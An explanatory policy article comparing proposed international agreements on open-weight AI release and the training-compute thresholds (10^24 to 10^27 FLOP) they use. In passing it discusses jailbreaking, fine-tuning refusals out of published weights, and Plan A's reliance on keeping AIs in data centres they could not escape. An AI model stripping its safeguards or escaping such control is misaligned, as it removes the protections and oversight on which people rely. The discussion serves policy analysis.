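# How proposed international bans on open model release define capability thresholds

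## What a release threshold is and which proposals contain one

A release threshold is a level of capability above which a rule forbids a developer to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Since late 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements that would set such a level. Most do so indirectly, by forbidding the training or transfer of models above it, which also rules out publishing them. Capability is hard to define in a legal text, so the drafts generally use a proxy, usually the amount of computation used in training. Some add a test of what the finished model can do.

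### Weights, compute and tests

Training a model means adjusting its weights, also called parameters, until its outputs are useful. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can reliably tell what a model will do by inspecting them. If the developer publishes the weights, which is called an open release, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. The result is an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from "open source", because many so-called open releases leave out the training data or the full code, which an outsider would need to rebuild the model from scratch. But the weights are enough to repurpose the model, and producing them is the expensive part of the work, so rules about release are in practice rules about publishing weights.

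Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps that go into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. The counts are enormous. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. One such chip running at its rated speed would need some 128 years for that job, and a thousand of them would need nearly seven weeks. (Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they take longer.)

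Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, therefore treat a training-compute cutoff as an "initial filter", Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's phrase, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A compute cutoff also suits inspectors because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. However, better methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so a fixed cutoff becomes looser over time.

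Post-training is the training a model gets after its large initial run. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, work through problems and refuse harmful requests. It matters for open release because anyone who has downloaded the weights can do more of it, with good or bad results.

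A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for a specific, seriously harmful ability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The results depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the ability by prompting the model, giving it tools, or training it further. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of prompts can shift results significantly. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to elicit it.

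Many drafts set a lower threshold, above which a developer must report its work, accept monitoring or obtain a licence, and an upper threshold, above which the activity is forbidden. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, calls the lower one the Danger Threshold and the upper one the Moratorium Threshold, while Scher and colleagues call them the Monitored Threshold and the Strict Threshold.

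### Why release is a decision of its own

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on servers it controls and sells access to it. It can monitor for misuse, close accounts, add filters, or withdraw the model as soon as it learns of a problem. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these controls over that model.

The first loss from open release is the ability to recall a model, because people copy the weights and deleting the original files does not affect the copies. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Under Miotti's treaty, states would have to prepare emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and the example Miotti gives is to withdraw access to its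 programming interface. That works for a model on a company's servers, but not for weights already on thousands of private machines.

Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. A chat model refuses many harmful requests because of its post-training, and further training can undo that. Users can often get around a closed model's refusals too, by "jailbreaking" it with certain patterns of dialogue. But the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that even if someone solved jailbreaking, anyone with the weights might still be able to remove the refusals by training. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's safety training accidentally when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and that standard evaluations often miss the change.

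Developers receive no logs from a model that runs on someone else's hardware, so they have little means of monitoring its use and must rely on the licence terms to control it. Özcan and colleagues consider these terms a weak control, citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. They also describe the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor misuse after an open release and emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand.

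So the regulator has to decide before publication. A regulator who wrongly blocks a release can permit it later, but cannot reverse a release that was wrongly permitted, even if someone discovers a year later how to elicit a dangerous ability that the tests missed. This is a good reason to treat release separately from training or hosted use, where regulators can still correct a mistake later.

How low the threshold should be remains an open question, because blocking a release also has drawbacks. The signatories of the industry letter argue that defenders against cyberattack need models comparable to those the attackers have, and that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss. They also argue that closed models can be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. How much these benefits matter surely depends on the model. Özcan and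 colleagues describe the dangers at length but would still allow open release of models shown to be safe, with a stricter test for more capable models.

### Eight proposals

Few of the proposals contain a release threshold in the literal sense. Most set a threshold for training, deployment or possession, which covers open release along with much else. The proposals also differ a good deal in purpose.

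Four of the proposals aim to keep AI that surpasses humans from being built for a long time. The earliest, Miotti's treaty of November 2023, would have states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, civilian or military, of any system above a compute cap until an international agency has compelling evidence that such systems can be built and deployed safely. The text does not single out open weights, but its ban on transfer and possession clearly covers them. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a wider plan. Its stated aim is a response to extinction risk that holds for at least 20 years and relies on coordination between states rather than one state imposing its will.

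In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), Aguirre argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and for building powerful tools instead. He would limit the compute used for both training and inference (running a finished model). The inference limit is relevant to published weights because anyone who downloads a model skips the training and needs only the hardware to run it.

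The most elaborate of the four is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, by capping the scale of training, restricting certain research and moving large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* covers each of the fifteen articles and describes none on publishing weights. The draft would limit open release through the training cap, since there would be no new weights above the cap to publish.

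Two other proposals make permission depend on what a developer can show. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty pausing the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs and deployments, and developers could deploy a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. Open release would presumably count as deployment. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the earlier proposals in March 2025 and then put forward their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes would audit each model above a compute threshold during its development, and states would have to pause the work only if the institutes found an unacceptable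 risk.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, June 2025) provides enforcement mechanisms more than treaty text. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls meant to make training above a ceiling physically difficult as well as illegal. These controls combine limits built into chips, a registry of who holds the chips, and export and production controls. Like the MIRI draft, the proposal applies to training, so it would prevent the creation of dangerous weights but do little about those already published.

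The newest proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is the least like a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario, which the group's *AI 2040* announcement calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that nearly all AI chips go into data centres that both governments audit, and training continues under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together.

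Plan A's preferred arrangement, set out in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, would make almost all research on frontier models public immediately, including algorithms and code, but keep the weights inside the secured data centres. Many developers of open models today do nearly the opposite, publishing the weights but withholding the training data or the full code. Under the plan, the weights stay private out of concern that leaks would speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. The same concern applies whether a thief or the developer releases the weights, so a limit on release also needs good security for the weights it keeps private.

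The eight proposals come from researchers and campaigners. None is in force, and none appears to be under negotiation between states. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they outline a staged path to it that starts with far weaker commitments between the United States and China. Al Ramiah and colleagues also do not assume that the political will exists. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and policymakers may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they recommend incident reporting as an early step.

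### Open weights in 2026

The current political argument is about national restrictions, chiefly American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it intensified after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was then weighing action that included sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On July 24 NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI signed soon afterwards. Anthropic did not, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never advocated a ban and called instead for measures such as mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models,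 open or closed. It is uncertain how far open models now trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which put the lag at about 5 to 22 months depending on the task and expected it to shrink quickly. That estimate predates K3 by more than a year, and K3's reception suggests that the lag is now shorter, though it doesn't show by how much. The lag matters to anyone drafting a threshold because it is roughly how long governments have to act after a closed model shows a dangerous ability and before a model with the same ability is free to download.

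## Deciding which act the threshold forbids

The act an agreement forbids determines what governments can do about a model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and what its developer may do with it. If the agreement forbids only training, a company that already holds such a model can still put the weights online, because uploading a file is not training. If it forbids only publication, the company can keep the model and sell access to it. If it forbids possession, the company must delete the weights, as must everyone else who has a copy.

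### What the drafts forbid

Miotti's treaty has the widest clause, banning development, deployment, use, transfer and possession. Publication counts as transfer, because someone who posts weights for download gives them to anyone who downloads them. The possession ban also makes each downloaded copy unlawful, including copies from before the treaty. This would help where the publisher is anonymous or lives in a country outside the treaty, but it is the hardest part to enforce, since a state would have to search private computers for the files.

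"Transfer" may not cover publication, because a transfer normally has a recipient and an upload to a public website has no named one. Older arms treaties have wording that would settle this. In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the nuclear-armed states undertake "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" their weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids direct or indirect transfers "to anyone". A drafter could borrow either phrase, or add that making weights available to the public counts as a transfer. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues cites both treaties as precedents for controlling the sale of AI chips and the machines that make them, but has no equivalent clause for weights.

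The draft mainly restricts training. In Article I, states promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so in practice the draft relies on Article IV, which bans training runs above the upper threshold. Under Article II, unauthorised development beyond Article IV's limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. A "training run" is any process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the large initial run, but not copying, hosting or uploading the finished model.

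Articles V to VII cover chips, VIII and IX cover research, X covers inspections, and XI covers disputes. None of the first eleven articles restricts the publication of weights, and MIRI's summary describes no such clause in the other four.

The training cap alone leaves some gaps. A company that trained a frontier model before the agreement, and kept it private, could publish it afterwards without carrying out a training run. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025, and not all of them are open. Publishing an old model doesn't clearly fit Article I's ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI", though another state might argue that it does. Article IV also lets the agreement's technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but doesn't specify whether the developer may publish the result.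 A state that discovers an illegal run must report it and halt it if it is still going, but the article has no rule for the weights if the run has finished. The executive council could probably handle single cases under Article XI, which allows it to impose further restrictions on a state's AI activities. It would be simpler to add a sentence to Article IV forbidding anyone to publish the weights of a model above the cap, whenever and however they were produced.

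Scher and colleagues have good reasons for choosing training as the main target. Once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments also have to control its use, which takes more invasive monitoring. Inspectors can also detect the training of a new model in a data centre much more easily than the dangerous use of an existing one. If states agreed in time and nobody cheated, a release clause would be redundant for new models. The clause would still matter for old models and for any new model that the training restrictions failed to prevent.

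PauseAI's proposal would allow training only if safety is guaranteed, and deployment only if the model has no dangerous capabilities. It doesn't define deployment or mention open weights. If open release counts as deployment, hosted and published models must pass the same test. Because the test concerns what a model can do, a model that could help someone build a weapon but is trained to refuse would presumably fail. That standard is sensible for published weights, because others can easily train the refusals away, but severe for a hosted model, where the company can keep them in place.

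| Draft | Training | Possession | Transfer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Banned above the upper threshold | Banned above the upper threshold | Banned above the upper threshold | Not named, but falls under transfer |
| Scher and colleagues | Banned above the upper threshold | No clause on weights in Articles I–XI | Controls on chips, none on weights in Articles I–XI | No clause on weights in Articles I–XI; ban on publishing some research |
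| PauseAI | Above GPT-4's level, only with a guarantee of safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not named, but probably falls under deployment |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Allowed in audited data centres, under a rising ceiling | Weights stay inside secured data centres | From research data centres to those that run finished models | Banned for further advanced models |

### Old weights and new methods

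No agreement can recall weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that states could not feasibly stop people from using them, but think states could stop large modifications. Their draft therefore sets a separate upper threshold for post-training, at a tenth of the threshold for new training runs, and counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Without that second rule, someone could take an old open model and continue its initial training up to the threshold for new runs.

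The post-training cap prevents large upgrades but allows small ones. States need not report runs below the lower threshold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would reach that level in about a week. Fine-tuning a model to drop its refusals generally takes much less compute, so the cap does not preserve the safeguards of old open models, though it limits how capable further training can make them. That limit also depends on methods staying roughly as they are, and Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning compute would pose a major risk to the agreement.

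Partly for that reason, they restrict the publication of research. Article VIII covers training methods that would greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or cut the compute they need, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in making or designing AI chips. The technical body would classify each such activity as controlled or banned. States must not share banned research in any way, including by publishing, teaching, funding or hosting it. Weights are the product of a training method, not a description of it, so Article VIII would rarely apply directly to an open release. It might apply to the code released with the weights, because users need to know a model's architecture to run it, and the architecture could itself be banned research.

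In the longer term, PauseAI would similarly consider limits on publishing algorithms that make training much more efficient or get much more out of existing models. It suggests enforcing these limits the way states enforce bans on illegal pornography.

AI 2040: Plan A takes the opposite course, publishing the methods and withholding the weights. The disagreement is about which kind of publication does more damage. A new algorithm helps everyone who has chips and can't be withdrawn once it is known, while published weights help even people who have very few chips. Plan A acknowledges that the spread of algorithms is irreversible and proposes that regulators limit the discovery of new ones, but it argues that public scrutiny of AI development is worth the leaks.

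### The open-weights ban in AI 2040: Plan A

Of these drafts, Plan A comes closest to an explicit ban on open release. In a forum exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic wrote that the plan involves "banning any further advanced open-weight models". One of the plan's authors referred to "the open-weights ban" in reply, without disputing the description. Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI lab, also said the plan would ban open weights, and he thought it misleading to call it close to mandatory open source. The authors' rebuttal, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, disputes much of his criticism but confirms that they recommend open research "but not open weights".

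Neither side of the forum exchange defined "advanced". Plan A's transparency arrangement restricts weights according to where they are held. Research data centres produce new weights and store them in a database that no human can view directly, and the weights can leave only for the data centres that run finished models. Since nearly all AI chips would be inside this audited system, the ban would in practice cover almost any new model that needs a sizeable cluster to train. Plan A comes closest to specifying a capability level in its discussion of security, which says that leaked weights would not necessarily be fatal, but that protecting weights will probably be necessary once models are as capable as top human experts. The critic quotes a line from the scenario that AIs "released publicly" should be bad at AI research. That could serve as a capability test, but "released" there seems to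 mean available to use through a data centre, not to download. Negotiators working from Plan A would have to define "advanced" themselves.

The rebuttal to Krier gives two reasons for withholding weights. The first is that weights are easier to abuse, because training the refusals out of a finished model takes far less compute than training a model without refusals from published code. The second is that training code and data are easier to audit than weights, which are for now "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". Some commenters disputed the second reason. One preferred weights to code and data because more of the existing techniques for examining a model need only the weights. Another argued that access to weights matters more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, because the code and data then show less about how the finished model will behave in unfamiliar situations.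 An author then conceded that most of the training data would stay hidden too, which considerably weakens the argument about auditing but doesn't affect the one about abuse.

Another reason is that the plan's safety case rests mainly on "control", which Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* as keeping AIs inside data centres that they could not escape from even if they tried. An open release would immediately put the model outside those data centres.

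The critic in the forum exchange was more worried about surveillance. If nobody can download new advanced models, people can use them only on computers that governments monitor. Plan A allows some use with "zero data retention", where the provider keeps no record of what users type or receive. But by the critic's account, it allows at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for this kind of consumer use, and only with weaker models. The allowance for use without that protection is 100 billion, a million times as much. People who run a published model on their own machines avoid the problem entirely, so a release ban would reduce privacy.

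The author who replied said that Plan A "would still work OK" if it dropped the ban and allowed far more private use, and would still be better than the other plans on offer. The reply was short and, by the author's own account, written late at night. It did not explain how control would be maintained after a model as capable as a top expert was published. The concession makes most sense for models below that level. If the authors meant it more broadly, it is hard to reconcile with their view that models at that level will probably need secure weights.

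### Why release might need a lower threshold

A drafter who would not ban open release altogether might still set a stricter threshold for it than for training or hosted use. One reason is that a developer who publishes a model gives up controls over it, above all the ability to recall it and to keep its safeguards working. Another is that other people can improve a published model without anyone having to test the result, whereas a host can retest its model whenever the model changes. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the second concern about Plan A, arguing that if labs must publish new techniques, someone might use them to raise existing open models to dangerous levels of capability.

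Suppose a model without safeguards would do unacceptable harm at capability level *D*, a host's safeguards make an extra *s* of capability tolerable, and outsiders could add *g* after publication. A regulator could then allow hosting up to *D* + *s* but publication only up to *D* − *g*, so the two thresholds differ by *s* + *g*. If developers learned to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, the publication limit would rise to *D* + *s* − *g* and the gap would shrink to *g*. This treats capability as a single number, which is a simplification, and nobody has good estimates of *s* or *g*. Still, irreversibility alone does not produce the gap. It makes mistakes permanent, but a regulator who knew *D* would have no reason to treat hosting and publication differently if the safeguards held and nobody could improve the model.

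Regulators also have better evidence when they decide on a release than when they decide on training. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but that nobody can confidently predict these beforehand, so they use compute as a proxy. By the time a developer wants to publish a model, testers can examine it. A release threshold can therefore refer to what a model does, even if the training threshold in the same treaty has to be a compute figure.

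The main difficulty is setting the gap, *g*. A cautious regulator could always imagine more improvement, and so never permit a release. This would hurt people who use open models for good reasons. In their open-weights letter, Microsoft and other companies (2026) stress that anyone can inspect and modify such models and run them on their own infrastructure. Hosted access does not fully replace any of this. Refusing a release also prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable model. There is still a case for a gap, but these problems are reasons to tie the threshold to evidence, as Özcan and colleagues do with their tiers of release, and to review it.

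A more basic reply is that a release-only rule would not restrict closed or secret development. A company could still train a model of any size and use it internally, and a government running a covert project would not want to publish its model anyway. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about an AI that acts against human interests on its own, which it could do without ever being released. A release-only rule might even help the companies with the largest closed models by removing some of their free competitors.

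NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says in its report on open weights that closed models are currently good indicators of what open ones may be able to do later. It therefore wants the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, and to require them where it has the authority, especially for models that are ahead of the open ones. Plan A also calls for a smaller gap between the models that AI companies use internally and those everyone else can use.

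This reply is convincing against a release threshold alone, but not against one combined with a limit on training. Which to negotiate first depends on the harm that most worries the drafters. If it is misuse by many small groups, release is the most important act to restrict. If it is loss of control over an AI, or a few people using one to seize power, the danger can arise inside a single company or government, and only rules on training and internal use would address it.

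### A model that may be hosted but not published

Suppose a treaty adopts the MIRI draft's rules on training and adds a release clause invented for this example. The clause forbids publishing a model's weights, or sharing them with anyone except approved recipients, if the model gives a non-expert substantial help towards a biological weapon after testers have trained away its refusals. For hosted models, the treaty applies the same test to the version customers use, with refusals, filters and account monitoring in place.

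In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with half the compute that the treaty allows. It reports the run in advance and inspectors approve it, so the training is lawful. When testers ask the hosted version dangerous questions, it refuses to answer, and filters catch most attempts to get round the refusals. The testers then fine-tune a copy until it stops refusing, and find that it gives substantial help. The company may therefore sell access to the model but may not publish the weights.

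A university might ask for the weights to study them. The treaty can allow this if the university is an approved recipient with secure computers, because the clause treats a transfer to a known party differently from publication. A ban on all transfers at this level would prevent the research and conflict with the MIRI draft's rule that developers give the technical body copies of their models on request.

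Six months later a customer finds a way past the filters. The company closes the account, takes the model offline for a few days and repairs the filters. It could not have done any of this if it had published the weights. But if an employee leaks the weights during those six months, the release clause allows the employee to be punished but cannot undo the leak, so the treaty also needs a duty to keep such weights secure.

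If the company never sells access and uses the model only to speed up its own AI research, the release clause does not apply, and only the rules on training offer any oversight. If a developer in a country outside the treaty has already published an equally capable model, the clause would still bind the company but would protect hardly anyone. The drafters would have to decide whether to allow an exception for such cases. An exception would let the least cautious country determine how capable a model the others may release. Without one, the treaty's members would give up the benefits of open release for little gain in safety.

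## Setting a training-compute cutoff

The release clause in that example depends on tests of a finished model. A ban on training has to apply before there is a model to test, so drafts that ban training generally state the limit in FLOP. The upper thresholds in five of the proposals run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the choice of number largely determines which new models anyone could publish. With a limit of 10²⁴, nobody could lawfully repeat the training of the leading open-weight models of 2025, while a limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed the training of every model that existed in early 2025.

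### Why drafters choose compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data it will process. The MIRI draft would require anyone planning a run above the lower threshold to submit this estimate, along with the training code and data, and wait for approval. The model's abilities become apparent only after training, and MIRI argues in a post explaining its thresholds that it may be too late to contain the model by then. For this reason, MIRI uses a compute limit even though it would prefer a limit on capabilities.

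A numerical cutoff also leaves less room for dispute. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap hindered the development of larger warheads without requiring the two sides to agree on which warheads were too destructive. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered other quantities that affect what a cluster of chips can train, such as how quickly the chips read from memory and exchange data. They thought these were too complex and variable to trigger a pause, though inspectors might use them in secondary checks.

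The link between compute and capability is less certain. Scaling laws let a company predict, from small experiments, how accurately a much larger model will predict text. MIRI points out that this accuracy means little until someone connects it to real tasks, such as carrying out AI research. The benchmarks that might provide that connection are notoriously hard to match to real use. The laws also assume fixed training methods and data, and both are improving quickly. They support the claim that a model trained with ten times the compute will be more capable, but a negotiator can't use them to tell whether it will be dangerous. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk.

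Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this weakness because they think testing for dangerous capabilities is a worse alternative. Such tests can find only the dangers someone has thought to test for, whereas a compute ceiling also limits unknown dangers, at least if they arise as models scale up.

### The thresholds in each draft

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds compute thresholds in four of them. The table adds Miotti's 2023 treaty. Each draft bans the activity above its upper threshold. Above the lower threshold, Scher and colleagues require approval and monitoring, Miotti requires regulation and safeguards, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence, and Aguirre requires a report to the regulator.

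| Draft | Upper threshold (FLOP) | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | None in FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Post-training banned above 10²³ FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents monitored |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵, with the reservation below | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Upper limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, lower limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
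| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Upper limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, lower limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ as the strict threshold in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The proposal's own discussion of thresholds mentions 10²⁵ only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, and doesn't argue for it over 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the listing may well reflect what the group had in mind, but a drafter could not cite the proposal as a reasoned case for 10²⁵. The figures for *A Narrow Path* also come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who used its April 2025 edition.

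The totals are not strictly comparable because the drafts count operations differently. Keep the Future Human, for instance, includes the compute used to prepare the training data, so its cutoff of 10²⁷ operations is somewhat stricter than it looks.

Aguirre's limits in FLOP/s apply to how fast a finished model runs. The upper limit, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, and the lower limit is the rated speed of about 1,000. These limits would matter to a large company running a model at scale. Someone who downloads published weights and runs them on a few machines would stay far below both, so the limits add little protection against small groups misusing open models.

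### MIRI's case for 10²⁴

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do the work of AI researchers. MIRI acknowledges this, so it sets its cutoff below the compute used to train existing models that have not proved dangerous in the sense it cares about, rather than trying to estimate where the danger begins.

The cutoff is a third to a fifth of the compute used to train three open-weight models available in 2025, and much further below that of the largest closed models. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was then near the state of the art, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer built from V3 by reinforcement learning, took about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

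MIRI gives several reasons for setting the cutoff below the level of those models, even if they are safe enough. Evaluations are poor at showing how capable a model is. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research inside the companies. MIRI compares continuing to develop more capable models to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake.

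The other main reason is the delay before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be one to two years from its post. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of the agreement would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI wrote. That is in the range of DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B or a little above it, so a new model at the cutoff would roughly match the models that MIRI had chosen to stay below. MIRI suspects that the true rate of improvement is faster than threefold. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to stop the margin below those models from shrinking further once the ban begins.

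According to MIRI, the agreement would still be a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when it begins. Inspectors would check that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only approved methods, but nobody would check smaller runs. The agreement therefore also depends on 10²² FLOP not being enough to train a superintelligence, even with methods discovered illegally. Scher and colleagues say that models trained at this scale have so far appeared innocuous.

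MIRI also wanted to avoid regulating ordinary users. A hobbyist is unlikely to reach 10²² FLOP by accident. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴, and MIRI thinks such an unusually long run might attract notice. Miotti's treaty sets a lower threshold of 10²¹. A single H100 performs that many operations in under twelve days at its rated 16-bit speed, so the treaty could require individuals and small university groups to adopt safeguards and possibly undergo audits.

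Scher and colleagues defend a cutoff below the current frontier by citing arms treaties that required reductions. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. So states do sometimes agree to limits below what they already have. But those treaties made the leading powers give up weapons, while the MIRI draft would leave existing models in use and forbid anyone to train new ones as large. A country that had not yet trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 would have to rely on other countries' models for as long as the agreement lasted. That country's negotiators would probably find the naval comparison unconvincing, although existing open-weight models would make the disadvantage easier to accept.

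### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

MIRI estimates that a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about a million dollars. At the same price per FLOP, a run at 10²⁷ would cost about a billion. A small company or a well-funded university could afford the smaller run, while only a few companies and governments could afford the larger one. The proposals all aim to prevent superintelligence from arriving before anyone can control it, so the thousandfold difference between these cutoffs needs some explanation.

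Miotti and MIRI both set the cutoff at 10²⁴ FLOP but justify it differently. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, a policy paper that accompanied the treaty, describes 10²⁴ FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT" and supports it with three signs that human-level AI might be close: GPT-4 had scored at about the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power around the 2020s, and several leaders of AI companies expected human-level systems within a few years. Miotti adds that the cap would not affect the vast majority of AI development, which uses far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

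These are reasons for having a low cap soon, but hardly for choosing 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵, because none of them connects a particular amount of compute to a particular danger. MIRI argues this point better, since it at least names models above the cutoff and explains why it wants a margin below them.

Aguirre treats the compute cap as a backstop in case other rules fail. He thinks a hard limit on compute can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but is unlikely to stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society or cause acute harm unless it is quite low. To address those risks, he would make developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous strictly liable for any harm. He would also require them to get licences based on evidence of safety, with tougher requirements for more capable systems. The MIRI draft relies almost entirely on its training cap and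 limits on research, so the cap has to be low enough to exclude any model that might be dangerous.

Under Aguirre's plan, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be below the cap, but regulators could still refuse to let the developer publish it. He opposes any exemption from the safety criteria for open-weight models, and says assessors should assume that people will strip out any removable safeguards from a widely available model. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than Miotti's upper threshold, but this doesn't mean his plan would allow the release of models that much larger.

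The proposals also differ on whether existing models should fall above the line. Aguirre writes that 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any AI system had used at the time, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower figure. His cap would have stopped future growth without making any current product unlawful to train. This is politically convenient, and he presents the plan's minimal intrusion as a merit, since only a few large companies would have to comply. However, the cap leaves no margin below the existing frontier. If MIRI is right that nobody knows where the danger begins, then 10²⁷ being higher than any past run is no evidence that a run just below it would be safe.

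Miotti's position seems to have changed. After proposing his treaty, he co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which sets a cap a thousand times higher than the treaty's. This is probably partly because *A Narrow Path*, like Aguirre's plan, relies on more than the cap. According to Aguirre, it would channel all frontier development through a single international body and ban certain kinds of AI outright. Its limit on processing speed is also ten times lower than Aguirre's. Even so, someone citing Miotti in support of a cutoff should say which document they mean.

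### Where open models fall

DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were among the strongest open-weight models of 2025, and all three used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI draft would have banned training them from scratch, so there would have been no weights to publish. Miotti's treaty would have banned training, publishing, downloading or keeping them. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have permitted all three. They are also below the lower thresholds in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, so under the compute rules alone their developers would not have had to report them.

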